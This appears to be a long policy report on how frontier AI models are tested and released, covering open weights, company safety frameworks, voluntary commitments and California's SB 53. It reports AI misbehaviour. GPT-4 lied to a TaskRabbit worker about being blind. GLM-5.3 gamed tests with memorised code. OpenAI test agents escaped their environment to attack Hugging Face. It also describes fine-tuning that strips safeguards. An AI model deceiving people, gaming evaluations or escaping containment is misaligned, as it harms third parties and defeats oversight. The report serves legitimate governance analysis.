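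But few organisations can run the best open models themselves. The files for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, takes these figures from a report by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top. Most users of the largest models therefore rent them from a hosting company and give up some of the privacy, although they can change hosts.

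The evidence on competition is mixed. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. But Tom's Hardware reports that closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. Having a copy of a model also does not give its holder the means to build the next one. Open weights spread power more widely only for as long as some rich company or government wants to keep funding them. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, objected on commercial grounds, saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Meta itself moved from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, in 2026.

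People who accept these benefits can still disagree about the burden of proof. Some want evidence of serious harm before governments restrict publication, while others reply that such evidence may arrive only after an irreversible release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sided mostly with the first view. Toh and Jain report that it concluded the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. That was a defensible answer for the models of 2024, but monitoring a published model can inform only decisions about later ones. To inform the decision about a model's own release, testing has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

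### OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning test

OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the original version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore did so themselves with the larger of the two gpt-oss models before its release.

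OpenAI researchers imagined an opponent with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Next, they used specialist material and tools such as a web browser to train it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and they never released the resulting versions.

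The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. But it still scored lower than o3, OpenAI's closed model of that year, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The hacking training had little effect. Without hints, the model completed none of the exercises in simulated networks, mostly because it used its time and tools poorly.

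Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach this level in either field. That conclusion and the model's near-parity with existing open-weight rivals contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

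This was a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, and it would have answered several of the senators' questions to Meta. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, since it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same hostile training.

The absolute result is less certain. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and people who hold the weights can keep trying for years with better data and tools. Many of the tests came from outside OpenAI, but the company set the threshold and judged the outcome itself. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

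### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are now months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, so the lag behind their most advanced work could be longer.

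Estimates of the lag are somewhat higher for hacking. UK AISI found in July that open models trailed the frontier by about four months on short tasks and about seven in simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute put less weight on the network result because it came from fewer tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking.

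The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the model built working attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities.

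Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in this finding, but another tester also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked the model to carry out 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined drew on code the model had memorised, so scores on such tests may exaggerate its skill with unfamiliar software.

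Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, make most of the largest and best open models. American open models come from companies such as Amazon, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines. Developers in both countries commonly announce a model or offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, according to the software company Future AGI. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American developers often wait 100 days or more, if they publish the weights at all. RedMonk thinks these delays began as safety reviews and now have mostly commercial motives. Eleven days is long enough to run automated tests but too short for the social research that Solaiman had in mind.

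Some developers also stage releases by model size. In August 2026 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops and desktops, with larger versions to follow in the coming months, according to Uptime Institute's *Open-weights models fuel appetite for on-premises AI* (2026). Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under a standard open-source licence but kept commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4 trillion. Such restrictions mainly deter companies that fear a lawsuit. A developer that wants to learn from staging has to do so during the hosted period, by watching how people use the model, attempting hostile fine-tuning and letting outsiders test it, because it can't cancel the release once the weights are public.

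Governments have so far had little influence over this decision. Chinese developers have filing duties at home, and the US framework for reviewing models before release reportedly excludes open-weight models. In late July 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of the following week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to RedMonk. Such a ban would have had the same gap as LLaMA's licence, because law-abiding companies would have complied while everyone else still had the files.

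## GPT-4 and the voluntary commitments

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, offering only hosted access. In those seven months, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and brought in outside experts to attack it, though no law required this. The White House soon persuaded OpenAI and its rivals to promise similar tests for future models, and developers began to publish safety frameworks. Researchers have since graded the companies on these promises.

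### Seven months of testing

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the month training ended and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes what they found in an early version with few safeguards, and how the released version differed. The testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on the same questions about weapons, and in some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. But its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and it tended to be vague when asked for instructions with many steps. It could explain security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

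One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and a program for planning syntheses. GPT-4 used these tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and the same procedure could have worked for a dangerous compound. When the tester tried to buy one of the chemicals, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package still arrived at the tester's home. GPT-4 could therefore be risky when connected to other software, even if it seemed harmless in a chat window.

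The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined the more speculative danger that GPT-4 might copy itself to new servers and gather money and computing power without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot, and it replied that it had poor eyesight. ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective at the overall task of copying itself and gathering resources.

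That finding was weaker than it sounded because ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. The final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, improving on two of the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could judge this risk reliably until ARC had tested the final model with fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the release version on 10 March, four days before the launch, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

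The safeguards improved GPT-4. In OpenAI's internal tests, it was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for prohibited material. But OpenAI had designed and tested most of the safeguards in English, and it warned that they were brittle and that jailbreaks still worked.

Another reason to wait was OpenAI's fear that a dramatic launch would speed up a race between developers and lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect that race, and they predicted that waiting another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would slow it. OpenAI published the forecast and launched in March without waiting the extra six months.

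GPT-4's testers had one clear advantage over GPT-2's, because they worked on the full-sized model before the public had access to it. In other respects, OpenAI was still judging itself. It chose the expert testers, who mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it had published no threshold that would have stopped the release. It also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders had much less information for assessing the model than they had in 2019.

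### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The first serious interruption came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), its grounds were that OpenAI collected people's data unlawfully and without informing them, and had no system for checking children's ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

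In April, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali set its conditions for lifting the order (*ChatGPT*, 2023). By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data before people signed up and state a proper legal basis for training on users' data. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to its use of their data. It had to ask new users their age immediately and introduce real age checks by the end of September.

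OpenAI met enough of these conditions for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, as ANSA (2023) reported. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the company expanded its privacy policy, added ways to erase inaccurate information and gave European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data. Objecting was not easy, because the form for opting out of training, as ThePrint noted, asked people for detailed personal information, including prompts that showed OpenAI had processed their data.

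Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a binding power to take ChatGPT, a hosted product, off the national market within days, and OpenAI changed the product to get back in. But the power came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, so the conditions concerned privacy notices, forms for objecting to data use, and age checks. The Garante had no say over whether GPT-4 could help somebody plan an attack, and OpenAI's changes for Italy did not make the model less able to do so.

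The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before it started, and had failed on transparency and age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not run the public information campaign required in 2023. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* covered the announcement that December. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it.

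The case was decided on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act against it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened its penalty case on 26 January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, which made that authority the lead regulator. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the pending case to the Irish authority, because competence is determined when the final decision is made.

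The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) concludes that the authority's procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That may be too strong, since the legal questions remain open, but it fairly describes the effect on deterrence. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only fine of its kind in Europe. Three years after the breach, OpenAI had paid nothing. Any national authority can still use its emergency power under the GDPR to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

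### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

The United States had no comparable law, so the White House asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight of them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) begins with a duty to make sure products are safe before they are released to the public. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a step to take while the government worked on regulation. Apple signed in July 2024.

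In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including most of the American developers above, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. More companies joined later.

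| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Company staff and outsiders attack the model to find dangers | The company measures severe risks against thresholds that it has published |
| When to hold a model back | No rule | When safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold |
| Other main promises | Share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, report abilities and limits | Publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025 |
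| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The company reports on its own progress |

The White House commitments covered fewer models than their language suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and it named GPT-4 among those existing models. A company could therefore have released a model as capable as GPT-4 without the commitments requiring any tests. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This included new models from developers who were behind the leaders, but still excluded a new model that was cheaper or smaller than the company's flagship.

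Some of the commitments called for outside scrutiny, but PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A company could also test a model as promised, find something alarming and release the model anyway.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the Seoul signatories' further promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. This is the only clause in either set of commitments that could have kept a finished model off the market. But as the law firm Freshfields explains, each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies were supposed to consult governments about these thresholds but did not need their approval, so a reckless company could set lax ones and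 still comply.

### Grading the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model. They searched for public evidence dated up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

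The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit what the first group was already doing. If so, a high score is poor evidence that the White House changed a company's behaviour, which the study could not measure.

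Some of the scores are easy to misread. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, mainly because half of them made no such products and got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose security details that could help thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish proof of compliance.

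Companies can less easily blame secrecy for poor results on the indicators most closely tied to release decisions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their testers had covered every area of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. The government may have known little more than the public did about the other 14 companies.

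### From a test result to a release decision

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the core of a good safety framework is a set of matched thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach a corresponding level. If the developer cannot achieve that protection, it must pause development or release until it can.

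Help with biological weapons is a useful example because the main developers all treat it as a risk. OpenAI sets its threshold at meaningful help for novices, which is the High level that it applied to gpt-oss. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a similar threshold at significant help for people with basic technical training. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set its threshold at giving people with modest resources enough extra help to cause severe harm. All three definitions concern what a person could do in the real world, which nobody can safely test directly.

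Developers rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory questions and trials with novices, and someone must judge whether the results show that a model provides meaningful help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for stronger protections. It chose to act as if the model had reached it and applied those protections.

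For a hosted model, those protections include classifiers and monitoring. They also include security for the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers or monitoring. A developer that releases the weights openly cannot rely on these protections, so OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss modified for misuse.

The last step is sign-off. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who decide. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At Google DeepMind, an internal body reviews a safety case before general release. A framework can require these people to write down their reasons, which is valuable, but they all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

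Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues agree that the benchmark was ambitious for such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't fully explain the low marks.

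The companies were weakest in the areas that matter most when results are ambiguous. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Almost none described how they would look for kinds of danger they had not already listed. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, a role that exists in banking and aviation partly to resist pressure from colleagues to move quickly.

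These grades are for documents, and a company can ignore a good policy or run careful tests that it never describes. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, for example, because its wording was more explicit, while two other assessments that counted research and model cards put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework.

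### Broken promises

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by the French summit in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that still had not done so by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI later released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that did very well in hacking tests in 2026. None of the six faced a penalty for missing the deadline, because the commitments did not include one.

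Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. In July 2025 it released its leading model, Grok 4, without a model card, which is a shorter document similar to a system card. This was a clear breach because anyone could see that the card was missing.

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, weeks after making the model available in March 2025. It explained that the first release had been experimental, but the public was already using the model. A report published after release can still help researchers and customers, but it comes too late to inform objections to the release.

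Companies have also become more secretive about matters they had promised little about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

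Part of that fall comes from the method, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. But companies that had been scored before also lost points. OpenAI dropped by 14, Meta by 29, Mistral by 37, Anthropic by 5 and Google by 6. In some cases a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish, which the new indicators cannot explain.

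The index also shows the limits of the system cards that developers do publish. Most developers report tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

### Promises too vague to break

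OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI already had stronger models, so it was probably right under the White House's September wording. But GPT-4.1 was a major product for programmers, and customers might reasonably have expected a safety report. The dispute was over the meaning of "frontier", and OpenAI was interpreting its own commitment.

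Other White House commitments were even vaguer. The signatories agreed to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, with no indication of what would count as enough. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Almost any effort would probably have earned that point. Wang and colleagues concluded that commitments this general may not mean much.

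The frameworks have the same weakness where they would require a company to give something up. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers said they "may" pause development, or would take measures "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several developers measured the risk of their models against what competitors had already released. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so it can lower its standards and still comply with the framework.

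There is a decent argument for being vague about which tests to run, but a weaker one for leaving the outcomes undefined. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative two years later, and a company bound to a bad test might have wasted effort on it and missed a real danger. A developer can leave the choice of test open and still name the person who decides, the deadline for publishing the reasons and the result that would stop a release. Specific wording also carries more financial risk now that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

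### Promises rewritten

A company can also avoid breaking a voluntary commitment by changing it. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August 2025, a month after the model's release. The draft was never a binding promise, even by the standards of voluntary commitments.

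Anthropic's revision mattered more because its policy had been the template for many others. Since 2023 the company had said it would pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment but kept a much narrower one, to consider a delay if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

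Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, while the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In 2023 it had hoped its example would lead to common rules, but governments had moved more slowly than it hoped. It had also found some thresholds hard to apply because test results were often inconclusive. The new version of its policy separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes the policy as it stood that June as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals, with outside review in some cases.

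Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the greater openness but worried about losing a fixed stopping point. Under the old policy, a particular test result was supposed to stop work. With regular reports instead, risk could rise a little each time without any one report causing alarm. A simpler complaint is that Anthropic had always known its rivals might not pause, and its promise to stop regardless was valuable mainly because it would be hard to keep.

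Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is plausible, and the company at least announced the change and defended it in public. That is better than weakening a framework without listing or justifying the changes, a practice Stelling and colleagues criticise elsewhere. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the company learned something or backed down. But Anthropic's openness did not help the customers, employees or legislators who had relied on its promise to stop, since they had no say in the revision and no remedy after it.

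In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for technical testing and audits of frontier models. He wanted a body outside the company to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet safety standards.

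## United States laws on frontier models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if it posed too great a danger, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Congress is considering a bill that would replace these laws with stricter federal rules.

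### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut down every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

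The California bill fell short of licensing because it would have let developers judge the risk of their models without an official's advance approval. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued over violations, leaving a court to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

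Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill modest because the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules on such risks.

Developers of open-weight models objected more specifically that they would have stayed responsible for copies other people had altered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Legislators responded by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The complaint about altered copies was harder to address. Because fine-tuning can cheaply remove safeguards, a developer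 taking reasonable care might have had to keep a dangerous model's weights private. Opponents saw this as the bill's main fault, though supporters could fairly say the bill was meant to have that effect.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His point about size was more a reason to extend the bill to smaller models than to veto it. His demand for evidence had more force in 2024, when nobody had seen a language model cause harm close to the scale described in the bill.

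Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify", and legislators used the report to write a second bill.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and reliant on transparency. A draft the committee analysed required annual audits by outsiders, but the final law does not.

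Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the Act, large developers have most of the duties and are the only ones the state can fine. A developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else for use, modification or copying. This includes restricted release and publishing weights, but not providing a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

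A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively itself. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and incident response. The company decides where to set each threshold and can change the framework at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law allows changes as large as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

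A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish this information in a system card. If the law had applied in 2025, xAI would probably have violated it by releasing Grok 4 without a model card, assuming the model's training passed the threshold. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

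The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

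Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential, and they are the state's main way under the Act to learn about a model before its release.

**Incidents.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four types of incident:

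- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

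Thieves could therefore copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering the first of these, as long as nobody got hurt.

**Whistleblowers.** Developers may not stop employees who work on the risk of such incidents from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees' reports matter a great deal because the Act gives officials no power to inspect a company or test its models.

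**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### A release under SB 53

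Suppose a large developer finishes a model in March, begins using it internally in April and plans to offer hosted access in June. In May, tests suggest that the model gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The developer's framework requires strong filters for models with that level of capability.

Before June, Cal OES may receive a summary of the risks from internal use. That summary might not mention biological weapons, since the company's own staff are unlikely to build them. The developer does not have to disclose the May results until launch day, when it must publish a summary of them, so state officials may not see them before the public does.

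If the developer installs the filters and reports the results honestly, it has complied, even if outside experts think the filters are inadequate. If it launches without them, the Attorney General can sue only after the launch and only for a penalty. If it first rewrites the framework to make the filters optional, it has 30 days to publish its justification, by which time customers may already be using the model. Hiding the results would be a separate violation. The Attorney General might find grounds for action in other California laws, but SB 53 does not allow any official to delay the launch.

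A company may still stop voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026).

### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had launched the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

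OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability, though it admitted it had no definitive test for it. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it resolved the question in its own favour on the day of the launch, and a framework is supposed to settle such questions before there is a finished product to sell.

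The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public.

A more serious event, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell outside the law's reporting rules. OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of a test, and they broke out of the test environment to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

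On 10 August Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI ruled out three of the four types of reportable incident and doubted that the remaining one, deception, applied. The agents had escaped OpenAI's controls, but a report was compulsory only if they had done so by deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI later asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

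At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to California's laws in general and does not name SB 53. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

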